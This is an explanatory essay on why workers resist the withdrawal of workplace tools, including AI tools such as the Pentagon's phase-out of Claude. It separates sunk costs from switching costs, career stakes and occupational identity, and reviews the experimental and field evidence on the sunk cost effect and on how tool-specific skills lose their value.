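# Sunk costs and occupational identity as obstacles to withdrawing AI tools

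## Why might people resist losing a tool they use at work?

Employers, governments and software vendors regularly withdraw tools that people use at work. For example, a hospital may switch off software that advises its doctors, a bank may retire an old accounting system, or an air force may give up an aircraft its crews spent years learning to fly. Users often object, sometimes openly and sometimes by quietly carrying on as before. The management scholar Kanter, in *Seven Reasons Why People Resist Change*, describes resistance ranging from foot-dragging to petty sabotage and outright rebellion. The reasons matter to whoever has to carry out the change, because a better replacement may persuade someone who thinks the new tool is worse but will not help someone who expects to lose a promotion.

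People usually resist for several reasons at once. In March 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and some staff stalled. Staff quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said that Claude was better than its rivals, that recertifying systems would take months, and that switching would mean losing AI agents that developers had built. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by October an executive at Palantir, a contractor whose military software had used Claude, was saying that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact.

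"Resistance" is a loaded word. Managers predominantly see resistance as an obstacle and assume that they know what must change (Warrick, 2025). Dent and Goldberg (1999), in *Challenging Resistance to Change*, trace the term to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used it to mean a force in a whole system that acts on managers and employees equally. They argue that the later idea, that managers must overcome resistance, gets in the way of successful change. A nurse who says that switching off an alert will harm patients may be right. It is safer to use the word neutrally, for any objection to withdrawing a tool or delay in doing so, whether or not it is mistaken.

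### What counts as a withdrawal, and who decides

Withdrawal means taking a tool away from the people who use it. If they get another one, the withdrawal is also a replacement. Decommissioning is the last step, when someone shuts the system down and nothing depends on it any more. This can happen long after most users lose access. Rationing is a partial withdrawal in which the organisation keeps the tool but caps its use by budget, by model (for example, staff keep only a cheaper version) or by number of users.

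Information systems researchers use a broader and looser term, "discontinuance". *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* (Soliman and Rinta-Kahila, 2020) reviewed 55 studies from 1991 to 2017 and found the term used for five things: refusing a system before trying it, dropping it soon after a first trial, quitting after long use, taking a break, and moving to a replacement. Some researchers had also applied it to people who only used a system less. Quitting and replacement matter most for withdrawal at work, because long use gives people skills, habits and a reputation that depend on the tool.

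Only nine of the studies in the same review dealt with decisions taken by an organisation; most looked at individuals and their own reasons for stopping. Their findings may not apply well to employees whose firm cancels a software licence, since those employees, unlike someone who gives up Facebook, did not choose to stop.

At work, a manager or minister often decides whether to keep a tool, staff use it, and a budget holder or the taxpayer pays for it. *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance on judging public spending, addresses this by asking officials to identify who receives each benefit and who bears each cost. They can choose from five groups: the public body making the proposal, other public bodies, households and individuals, businesses, and other organisations such as charities. Suppose a hospital drops a diagnostic program because it misses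 too many cases. Patients gain, the hospital saves the licence fee, and the doctors lose an hour a day. A doctor who complains about the lost hour and a manager who defends the decision can both be right about the facts.

### Five reasons to object

The simplest reason people resist losing a tool is that it is useful. Without it, they will do some of their work more slowly, less well or not at all. Bias isn't needed to explain why they object. A sound decision about withdrawing the tool counts this loss in full, though other considerations may outweigh it, since a useful tool can also be dangerous.

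A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover, and the sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of that spending. HM Treasury's rule is that sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next." The spending is the same whichever option one picks, so it cannot favour any of them. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila give the example of the German grocer Lidl, which spent seven years and an estimated half a billion euros developing a new inventory system, then dropped it and went back to its old systems. On the Treasury's rule, that half-billion was no reason to finish the project, and it does not show that stopping was a mistake.

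Past spending may have bought things that are still useful. HM Treasury tells officials to consider the next best use of resources they have already paid for, such as selling them. Training also leaves workers with a skill that makes today's work faster. A comparison of keeping and withdrawing the tool should count that speed because it affects future output, but not the hours spent learning.

Switching cost is the future cost of moving to another tool or way of working. It includes retraining, setting up, rebuilding whatever people had attached to the old tool, and working more slowly for the first few weeks. Unlike a sunk cost, it can still be avoided, so it should count in the decision. HM Treasury gives the example of a five-year contract for IT services, where the appraisal should include what it might cost to transfer to another system at the end.

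Much of the research on why users resist new software groups sunk costs with the costs of switching. Kim (2007), who surveyed 204 users of web browsers, listed six types of switching cost: uncertainty, commitment, learning, setup, lost performance, and sunk costs. This grouping makes sense for predicting who will resist, but it doesn't help in judging whether their resistance is justified, because sunk costs have already been incurred, while a decision could still prevent the others.

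A survey at a manufacturing company that was installing a new enterprise system (software that runs much of a firm's business) gives some reason to distinguish past effort from the effort of retraining. *The Effects of Switching Costs on User Resistance to Enterprise Systems Implementation* reports that transition costs and the losses employees expected raised resistance indirectly, by making the switch look less worthwhile, while sunk costs and uncertainty raised it directly. This is roughly what one would expect if employees considered retraining when judging whether the switch was worthwhile, and past effort influenced them separately from that judgment. However, the survey covered only one company, and a questionnaire cannot easily distinguish regret over past hours from worry about losing the skill those hours produced.

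This research borrows the idea of status quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement just because it is the present one. *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research* argues that scholars who adopted the idea have mainly measured rational costs and benefits, and paid much less attention to bias. A finding that switching costs predict resistance therefore does not show that the people resisting are irrational, since they may have weighed the costs and benefits.

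A career stake is the pay, rank or job security that a worker expects to lose if the tool goes. It grows with tool-specific skill, which loses most of its value when the tool disappears. The most enthusiastic users can have the most of this skill. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected the change to be hardest for the "power users" who had built the most customised workflows and learned the model's weaknesses by trial and error. Career worries can also lead workers to comply with a withdrawal. In a story that Air Force Times carried, one Pentagon official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

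The last reason is occupational identity, a worker's sense of who they are and what they are good at as a member of an occupation. An identity threat is an event that a person expects to damage the value, meaning or continuation of an identity. For example, a programmer may be known throughout the office as the only person who can get the old system to work. When the system is removed, she loses that role, even if her salary stays the same.

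The case for counting the programmer's loss in a decision is less obvious than the case for counting retraining hours, but it is decent. HM Treasury includes personal wellbeing among the benefits of public projects, and it asks officials to describe in words any cost they cannot price or quantify. By that standard the programmer's loss belongs in the assessment, though it may well be small beside the reason for the withdrawal. Of the five reasons, then, a sound decision should ignore only the sunk cost, because the other four are future losses that somebody will bear.

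### A worked example

Ten staff have each spent 100 hours learning tool A. Tool B would save each of them one more hour a week than A does, and it takes 40 hours to learn. For one person, the net gain from switching is

weeks of use × hours saved per week − hours of retraining.

Over a year of 48 working weeks, that comes to 48 × 1 − 40 = 8 hours a person, or 80 hours for the team. The 100 hours already spent on tool A don't affect this result, which would be the same if the staff had reached their current level in 10 hours or 1,000. Their skill does affect it, because B's one-hour advantage is measured against people who already work with A at full speed.

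Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the retraining time and how long the team will use B. Switching breaks even after 40 weeks. If the firm expects to drop B after 30, each person ends up 10 hours behind and the staff are right to object. Over a five-year contract, each person gains 200 hours. If B took 60 hours to learn, each person would be 12 hours behind after the first year and 36 hours ahead after the second. Two sensible people can therefore disagree about the switch because they expect B to last for different lengths of time, without either making a sunk cost error.

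Sometimes A is withdrawn without a tool B to replace it. If A saves each person two hours a week over working unaided, withdrawing it adds 96 hours of work per person per year, or 960 for the team. The decision then depends on whether the reasons for withdrawing it, perhaps a security flaw or a legal problem, justify that much extra work. The 100 hours of training are still irrelevant.

If one of the ten people switching to tool B is the office expert in A, and that expertise earns her $3,000 a year, she loses that income because the switch makes her expertise worthless. Her employer still gains 80 hours, but she keeps none of the time saved unless someone lets her go home earlier. She therefore has a good reason, involving no fallacy, to resist a change that benefits her employer.

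The expert's loss can disappear from an overall total, because the employer gains exactly the $3,000 it stops paying her. This comes close to what HM Treasury calls an economic transfer, which leaves one party poorer and another richer by the same amount, although wages pay for work and a transfer buys nothing in return. Officials may leave transfers out of the main cost-benefit calculation, where they cancel out, but must include them in the analysis of which groups end up better or worse off, and the expert's objection belongs there. If the employer kept paying her the $3,000, it would be no worse off on wages than before the switch, and it would still have the 80 hours.

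### Telling the reasons apart

A person may refuse to give up a tool, or agree and then do nothing, for any of the five reasons. Three hypothetical questions help to tell the reasons apart. Would the person still object if learning the tool had taken no time, effort or money? Would they object if the employer supplied an equally good substitute? Would they object if the employer guaranteed their pay and rank?

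To answer the question about free learning, the ten staff have to imagine that they know tool A as well as they do now but never spent the 100 hours learning it. If someone's objection then fades, the sunk cost effect was behind it. If the objection stays just as strong, past effort was probably not the main reason for it, however often the person mentions that effort.

How people respond to an "equally good" substitute depends partly on whether that description takes training time into account. Someone who would accept a tool that matches the old one after 40 hours of training was worried about losing something useful. If they would refuse that offer but accept a substitute that needs no training, they are objecting to the effort of switching.

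A guarantee of pay and rank removes a worker's career stake in keeping the tool. If the office expert drops her objection once she hears that her $3,000 is safe, she was objecting because of the money. This test works only if she believes the guarantee. A worker who has seen earlier promises lapse may keep objecting for financial reasons but appear to care about something else.

An objection that remains after all three changes suggests that occupational identity is the cause, but does not prove it. The first reason on Kanter's list is loss of control. People dislike having a change imposed on them, so she advises leaders to involve them in the planning and leave them some choices. A person might fight a withdrawal announced by email but accept the same withdrawal after helping to plan it. Others object because they think the decision is wrong for patients or customers, not because of any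 loss of their own.

People can also have more than one sufficient reason to object. If the expert would object over the money alone, and also over her standing as the expert alone, then resolving only one of these concerns would not end her objection. Asking about each separately would make both look irrelevant, so she also needs to be asked whether she would object if both were resolved. Even then her answers would be hypothetical, and it is easier to tell a manager "this will harm the service" than "I will lose my bonus". Better evidence comes from withdrawals in which an employer actually paid for retraining, provided a good substitute or protected people's jobs, because one can see whether the objections stopped.

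## Does money and effort already spent make people keep a tool?

Asking people whether they would object to losing a tool if it had cost them nothing yields only hypothetical answers. An experimenter can sell people the same thing at randomly chosen prices and see whether those who paid more use it more. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known sunk-cost experiment, which did this with theatre tickets.

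Researchers randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre to pay $15, $13 or $8. Buyers learned of any discount only after asking for a ticket, so the three groups should have been equally keen on plays. Over the first five plays, those who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets each on average, against 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

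This evidence is well known but fairly weak. After Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, fewer than 20 remained in each group. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 discount, even though people who received it had paid much less. The early differences are also significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. If the effect was real, it had faded by about six months after people paid.

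The rest of the paper consists of questionnaires for students. In one, they imagined running an airline company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the research budget to finish it. When other students considered starting the same project from nothing, against the same rival, only 10 of 60 said yes. The two groups differed in more than past spending, because the first group's plane was also 90% complete. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) point out in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that researchers have often confused the sunk cost effect with a separate urge to finish what is nearly done.

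A question about a printing press is closer to replacing a tool at work. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a computerised press for $10,000 that ran 50% faster than their current one at about half the cost. Of the students whose company had bought trucks, 77% accepted, compared with 53% of those whose company had bought a press. One reason students gave for refusing was "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money."

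Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions is weaker evidence for the sunk cost effect. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips fell on the same weekend. Thirty-three of 61 chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer took as a relatively pure case of the effect. But when other students imagined winning a choice of the same two trips from a radio station, 44 of 86 still picked Michigan. They had paid nothing, so sunk costs can't explain their choice. Perhaps they assumed that a $100 trip must be better, despite what they had been told. If so, the students who imagined paying may have assumed the same.

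### How a past loss can change a present choice

Arkes and Blumer think people hold on to what they have paid for because they do not want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine they had cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one.

They explain the arithmetic with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain. You have a $9 ticket to a football game that would give you four units of pleasure, but a blizzard makes going as unpleasant as losing $16, which is four units of pain. If the ticket was a gift, you don't mind whether you go, because 4 − 4 = 0. If you paid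 for it and add its price to the $16 for the storm, going feels like a $25 loss offset by the pleasure of the game. Going is then worth 4 − √25 = −1 and staying at home is worth −√9 = −3, so you go.

The mistake is adding the old loss to the new one. Someone who treated the $9 as gone would be indifferent again. A manager who still feels last year's losses on a failing system may make the same mistake, because another year of losses would add little to the pain while a recovery would bring great relief.

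Past spending may also change what people believe about the thing they bought. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the airline question and asked for the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested estimated it at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to invest or resulted from that decision. Either way, someone influenced by past spending may sincerely report that a tool is good without mentioning its cost.

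### Escalation after bad news

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after learning that it is failing. The management researcher Barry Staw ran the founding experiment in 1976. Business students played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two product programmes would receive an extra $10 million for development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, either good or bad for the chosen programme, and divided another $20 million between the two programmes. Students gave a failing programme far more if they had picked it themselves.

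The company had spent the same $10 million whoever made the choice, so reluctance to waste money cannot explain the difference. Staw's result suggests instead that people felt a need to justify their own decisions.

Staw's finding has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of his scenario to 425 people and analysed answers from 365, a sample about 50% larger than his. Participants put more money into whichever programme looked more promising. However, the replication left out a step in which Staw asked the people responsible for the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, which may have strengthened their commitment. FORRT's record for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one replication with mixed results. A preregistered attempt,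 *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but less reliably than decades of citations imply.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that behaviour that looks like the sunk cost effect has many causes, including protecting one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of information or alternatives. He draws on a 2012 meta-analysis of escalation by Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Sleesman also mentioned ego when he spoke to Delaware Public Media about a later review: "A sense of identity gets wrapped up into the project as well."

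Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) and estimated that 30 to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (2007), Wang and Keil analyzed 20 laboratory experiments and found that sunk costs had a stronger effect when the imaginary project involved IT. One plausible reason is that it's harder to see how much is missing from an unfinished program than from an unfinished building, so people stay hopeful for longer.

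These projects are unfinished, though, whereas most tools that organisations withdraw are already in use. People who have worked with a tool for two years know fairly well what it does for them, so they have less room for wishful thinking about how it will turn out.

### Does the effect appear with real money?

Roth and colleagues pooled about 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with higher sunk costs favoured the option they had already invested in by about half a standard deviation more than people with lower sunk costs (d = 0.496, 95% confidence interval 0.364 to 0.628). This means the typical person with higher sunk costs favoured that option more strongly than about 69% of people with lower sunk costs. The individual results varied widely.

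They distinguish decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into something unfinished, such as the radar-proof plane. The average effect was 0.581 for use and 0.443 for further investment, a difference that could be due to chance. The time since the payment mattered more. The payment's influence on use weakened over time, but its influence on further investment was strongest after a long delay. Workplace tools involve both kinds of decision, since staff decide how much to use a program their employer has already bought, and executives decide whether to renew or extend it. If the laboratory results carry over, the purchase price should soon stop affecting the staff's decisions but may go on affecting the executives' decisions.

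Training in economics made no significant difference to either kind of decision. Arkes and Blumer had found the same with the ski trips. About a third of students chose the more expensive, less enjoyable trip whether or not they had studied economics, even when they had learned about sunk costs earlier that term and their economics professor handed out the questionnaire in class.

Research on cars in Singapore tests the effect with much larger sums. Government policy makes new cars there very expensive, and the part of the price that buyers can never recover has varied over time. *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*, by Ho, Png and Reza, estimates that people drive about 0.5% more when this sunk cost is 10% higher. On that estimate, policy between 2009 and 2013 increased the average car's use by 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6%. Data from Hong Kong gave similar results.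 An earlier version of the paper (2013), which followed 7,398 cars between 2001 and 2011, describes a model in which the extra driving fades with time, as the extra theatre visits did.

A high price can also change who buys. When the price rises, people who expect to drive very little may decide against a car, so the remaining buyers will drive more on average even if sunk costs don't influence them. Ho, Png and Reza can only adjust for this statistically, because nobody assigned car prices at random.

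Corporate acquisitions come closer to an experiment. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the binding agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer ends up paying more for the same company, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the purchase. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found that buyers whose costs rose this way were less likely to sell the acquired business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental costs reduced the rate of sales by 8 to 9%, so if 100 businesses would otherwise have been sold in a given period, about 91 or 92 would be. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office, as one would expect if it comes from a person's own past spending.

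Other researchers looked for the effect and did not find it. In a large field experiment, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices. Roth and colleagues report that people who had paid more did not use more of it. Roth and colleagues also describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), in which players paid to sail to islands and then dug for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging or leave. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias when participants chose whether to continue a project with a second investment. Instead, participants became less willing to continue after spending more. According to Białek and colleagues, the same people did show the standard bias when they answered the traditional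 hypothetical questions.

The treasure hunters made many similar decisions and could learn from the results, whereas a chief executive makes few large acquisitions. The stakes also differed, since a household can forget the price of a bottle of water treatment far more easily than the price of a car in Singapore. Hypothetical questions may exaggerate the effect, as Negrini and colleagues' comparison suggests, but they can't explain all of it. For decisions about further investment, Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies than in hypothetical scenarios.

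The effect therefore seems to be real but often modest. The two strongest field estimates, 5.6% more driving and 8 to 9% fewer sales, are shifts in decisions that people made mainly for other reasons. On this evidence, past spending could delay a tool's withdrawal or tip a close decision, but it is unlikely to explain why a whole workforce refuses to give up a tool.

### Good reasons that look like the fallacy

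Someone who continues after heavy spending may be reasoning correctly. The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, whom Branwen quotes, argue that past spending often carries information about the future. If a company knows that a software installation will take between one and ten months, with each length equally likely, then after nine months without success it is certain to finish in the tenth. The nine months are a good reason to carry on. But if such installations nearly always either work within three months or never work, the company should give up after four months without success. Past spending has no bearing on the decision only when the chance of finishing next month is the same however long the project has run.

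They also point out that people have limited time to make up for the money and effort that trying something new takes. A bookkeeper two years from retirement may sensibly refuse to learn a new accounting program that would be worth the effort for a younger colleague with 20 years left to use it. This can't be the main explanation for the experimental results, however, because older people in Roth and colleagues' data showed a weaker sunk cost effect than younger ones in decisions about using what they had already paid for.

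A manager may also keep a system she championed to protect her reputation, since cancelling it may make her look incompetent and persisting may make her look determined. Persisting can then be rational for her even if it costs her employer money. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, by Desai and Chulkov, therefore separates a rational model of escalation from an irrational one. The employer loses in both, but teaching the manager about sunk costs could help only in the irrational one.

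Sometimes the people in charge know that a project is failing but cannot stop it. The sunk cost effect is also called the "Concorde fallacy", after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed at huge expense. Yet in an account Branwen cites, the British government privately considered the aircraft a commercial disaster and nearly cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles kept both countries in the project.

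### When waiting is worth a loss

Keeping a loss-making tool can also make sense because dropping it is expensive to reverse. Suppose a tool will lose $10,000 this year and is equally likely to earn or lose $60,000 next year. The organisation will find out which at the start of next year, and can stop using the tool then if it is going to lose money.

If the organisation keeps the tool, it loses 10 now, then earns 60 half the time and stops at no further cost the other half:

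−10 + ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 20.

If it drops the tool now, it avoids this year's loss. But it will have to reinstall the tool next year if the news is good, and suppose that costs 50:

½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × 0 = 5.

Staying is worth 20 and leaving is worth 5, so it should accept this year's loss. If reinstalling were free, leaving would be worth ½ × 60 = 30, so it should drop the tool at once.

| Cost of reinstalling | Value of staying | Value of leaving now | Better choice |
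|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | Leave |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | Stay |
| 60 or more | 20 | 0 | Stay |

The tool's original price is irrelevant to this choice, just as past training hours were irrelevant to the choice between tools A and B. The only good reason to wait is the future cost of returning to the tool.

People easily confuse what a tool cost to install with what it would cost to reinstall, because the first is often the best available estimate of the second. A manager who says "we can't drop it after spending 50 to install it" has committed the sunk cost fallacy if she means that the 50 would go to waste. But she may be right if she means that the organisation would have to spend another 50 if it later wanted the tool back. Asking her what reinstalling would cost today should reveal which she means.

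Staying is attractive because the organisation can stop next year. If it had to keep the tool whatever the news, it would expect to lose 10 overall, because the possible gain and loss of 60 would cancel out. Someone who argues for waiting should therefore be able to name the news that would change their mind and the date when they expect it. Otherwise, the waiting can go on for years.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out the same logic for firms that face changing prices. When returning to a market is expensive, a firm may rationally operate at a loss for a while, and a firm that has left may stay out even after the market recovers somewhat. Similarly, users should resist withdrawing a tool if they expect the withdrawal to be hard to reverse, and an organisation that has withdrawn a tool may not bring it back even if conditions improve.

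### Attachment that needs no spending

People can be reluctant to give up a tool even if they have spent no money or effort on it, because status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are, doesn't depend on past investment. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, can produce this bias by making what a change takes away seem larger than what it brings. A wish to avoid the trouble of deciding can also produce it.

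Suppose Ana paid for her copy of a program, Ben got his free and Carla has none, though all three could use it equally well. If Ana is more reluctant than Ben to give up her copy, the likely reason is the sunk cost effect. If Ben would want $200 to give up his copy but Carla would pay only $100 to get one, loss aversion could explain the difference. Ben is showing status quo bias if he would have defended whichever of two similar programs his employer happened to install first.

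Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, tried to separate some of these motives. Participants earned a lottery by working at a task, and could then swap it for one that was better on any reasonable view of risk. Most swapped, but 23% kept the old lottery. Ronayne and colleagues attribute only about a third of this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Switching lotteries requires no retraining and threatens nobody's career, so the result is fairly clean evidence that effort already spent can make people keep something inferior.

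Staff who get a tool free from their employer or a vendor and learn it in an afternoon have little sunk cost, but they may still resent its removal.

### Whose spending matters

The executive who bought a tool and the worker who learned to use it have invested different things. The executive spent the organisation's money and staked some of her reputation on the purchase. The best evidence for the sunk cost effect concerns people like her. In Guenzel's study, chief executives held on to businesses they had bought themselves. In Arkes and Blumer's airline question, 85% of students wanted to finish the plane when they imagined being the company's president, but only 64% did when they judged the same decision as outsiders. Arkes and Blumer draw no firm conclusion from that difference, because answers to their ski trip question had changed little when the trips were a prize. The replications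 of Staw's work are another reason for caution. Still, a successor who had no part in buying the tool will probably find it easier to cancel.

Most workers spent time and effort on the tool but no money, and the evidence for a sunk cost effect is weaker for time and effort than for money. Soman reported in 2001 that people respond less to time they have already spent than to money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) retested that claim. Psychologists still disagree about whether mental effort reliably produces the effect, since several attempts to repeat an early demonstration failed. Ronayne and colleagues' lottery suggests that effort can produce it, at least for a minority.

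Nearly all this research, like most studies of discontinuance, also concerns people who decided for themselves whether to continue. Applying it to workers whose employer decides is a guess, but it could be tested by comparing two colleagues who are now equally good with a tool, one of whom took 200 hours to learn it and the other 20. If past effort drives resistance, the slower learner should resist losing the tool more. If they resist equally, the hours matter less than what they can now do with it.

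## What does a worker lose when skill in a tool stops being worth anything?

A worker who is fast with a tool can earn more than a slower colleague, but only while somebody still uses the tool. In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker called training general if it makes a worker more productive at many employers, and specific if it helps only at the employer that provides it. He expected workers to pay for general training, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn, because an employer who paid for it might lose them to a competitor.

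Tool-specific skill doesn't fit neatly into Becker's scheme. A designer who knows a popular graphics program can use that skill at any firm that has the program, so in his terms the skill is general. If one firm drops the program, she can look for another that still uses it. But if the vendor shuts the program down, her skill loses most of its value at every firm at once.

The loss also depends on how quickly the worker can rebuild her skill. Suppose the office expert earned an extra $3,000 a year for knowing tool A and had expected to use it for another 20 years. If she can become the expert in tool B within two years, and the extra pay returns steadily over that time, she loses about $3,000 in all, rather than the $60,000 she might fear.

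### Why an expert may refuse a better tool

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who gets more productive with a technology the longer she uses it. Her productivity with any one technology is limited, so in the long run she can keep improving only by switching to better ones. She loses some expertise with each switch, and more with a bigger one. The prospect of that loss may stop her from switching at all.

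Some simplified numbers show how this works. An expert produces 100 units a week with tool A and a beginner produces 50. Tool B is 20% better than A for anyone who knows both equally well. People who switch keep a share c of their lead over a beginner, so the expert's output just after switching is

1.2 × (50 + c × 50).

If half of the expert's lead over a beginner carries over to the new tool, she produces 90 units, fewer than before. The beginner has no lead to lose and immediately goes from 50 units to 60.

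| Share of the expert's lead that carries over | Her output just after switching | How much better B must be for her to gain at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | Any improvement |
| 80% | 108 | More than 11% |
| 50% | 90 | More than 33% |
| None | 60 | More than 100% |

She may still come out ahead in time. Suppose half her lead carries over and she produces 90 units a week for six months before reaching B's full 120. She loses 10 units a week for six months, then gains 20 a week, so she catches up after nine months. Refusing to switch makes sense if her manager judges her on this quarter's output, or if her employer changes tools every six months, because she would never reach the higher output in that time.

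If the employer withdraws A, she has no choice, and her output falls to 90 while the beginner's rises to 60. Her lead shrinks from 50 units to 30. She may find it harder to justify her higher pay, even if the employer gives her time off to retrain.

### What happened to Flash developers

Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied what happened to people skilled in Adobe Flash when it fell out of use. Flash was a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and applications, and it took months or even years to learn. On April 29, 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter saying Apple would not support Flash on its phones and tablets. Many developers thought his technical arguments were a pretext for keeping control of Apple's devices.

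Horton and Tambe used records from an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers. They matched 1,397 freelancers who had worked with Flash to 1,342 who had not but had similar pay, experience and hours when the letter appeared, and compared how the two groups fared. By 2015, job openings for workers with Flash skills had fallen by more than 80%.

Hourly pay did not fall for freelancers with any Flash experience. Counting all their work, they earned as much per hour as the comparison group, and they were no more likely to leave the marketplace. But they worked an estimated 10% fewer hours, rising to about 20% fewer for someone who had done only Flash work, though both estimates are fairly imprecise. The most specialised also sent about 10% more job applications.

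Pay held up because workers left Flash about as fast as the jobs disappeared. Soon after the letter, more people were leaving Flash than taking it up. Each remaining job drew as many applicants as before, and those who still worked with Flash went from using it about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

Horton and Tambe explain this with a small model in which people work for two periods, first as beginners and then with experience. Say that beginners produce 80% as much as experienced workers and that people value next period's income at 90% of today's. A newcomer who picks the dying skill will have to start again as a beginner next period. To make up for that, the dying skill must pay her more now, by

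0.9 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 22.5%.

Pay for a dying skill can rise if employers still need some newcomers. If demand falls so far that they need none, pay drops until experienced workers could earn as much by starting over in another field, at 80% of the usual wage. It can't fall further, because they would leave. This floor exists only if other fields are large enough to absorb everyone who leaves, as they were for Flash.

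Horton and Tambe (2025) treat the skills workers gain on a job as part of their compensation, and this part suddenly shrank for Flash jobs. They conclude that employers can't expect to save money by keeping an old technology and hiring the experts left behind at low wages.

The workers' own accounts were more negative. In 2017, Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 people who had worked with Flash on the site. About half reported a significant fall in their Flash hours, and about 30% a significant fall in their Flash wages. They learned new skills mainly on paid jobs, and said they cut their bids by about 40% on average when a skill was new to them. That discount is a retraining cost, but it was probably brief or confined to a few jobs, since it doesn't show in their average pay. Some were still angry after seven years, and one wrote of Jobs that "he ruined everything".

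Flash developers' skills partly carried over to other work, much as Jovanovic and Nyarko assume in their model. Horton and Tambe estimate that experience with Flash raised pay for other work about two-thirds as much as experience in that other work did. Flash developers who knew HTML5, the main successor, worked more hours after the letter, while those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products worked considerably fewer.

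Flash is close to a best case for workers whose skill in a tool loses its value. Freelancers on short contracts can switch tools with their next job, and web development offers many related skills. Flash developers also had time to adjust, since Adobe did not announce until 2017 that it would end support, and set the date for the end of 2020. An employee has fewer options if her firm gives her six months' notice that it is withdrawing a tool and her rank depends on being the expert in it.

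### Why older and better-paid workers can lose more

Outcomes for Flash developers differed by age, which the average does not show. Horton and Tambe divided the developers into thirds by how long ago they had left school. Pay and hours fell for the oldest third, while the youngest third, if anything, gained. Younger developers asked for more money to work on Flash than on other projects, as one would expect if they were thinking about future skills. The oldest asked for similar pay for both, perhaps because they had fewer years left to use a new skill.

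Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, found a similar pattern across the US economy. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to see which workers each wave of technology affected. They then followed those workers' earnings in Social Security records from 1978 to 2016. They separated technologies that replace labour from those that help people do their jobs. The technologies that help people are the better comparison for a change of tools, because the job survives and only the skills it needs change.

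When helpful technology arrived, employers hired more people, but the benefits went to newcomers. Moving from the median level of exposure to the 90th percentile raised new entrants' earnings by 2.4 to 4.1% relative to existing workers, and cut existing workers' earnings by 1 to 1.7% over the next five years. Workers aged 25 to 35 lost essentially nothing, as did those who earned less than most people in the same occupation and industry. The best-paid 5% lost 4.6%, or about $23,000 over five years for someone earning $100,000 a year.

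Kogan and colleagues conclude that part of what the best-paid workers earn is a return on skill with the current technology. They compare workers with others who had similar past earnings but less exposure, so the best-paid workers' losses are unlikely to be explained just by unusually high pay falling back. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of technology from other changes in the labour market, gave a similar but noisier estimate of the average loss. By contrast, technology that replaced labour cut earnings by 2.2 to 2.9%, with little difference by age or pay.

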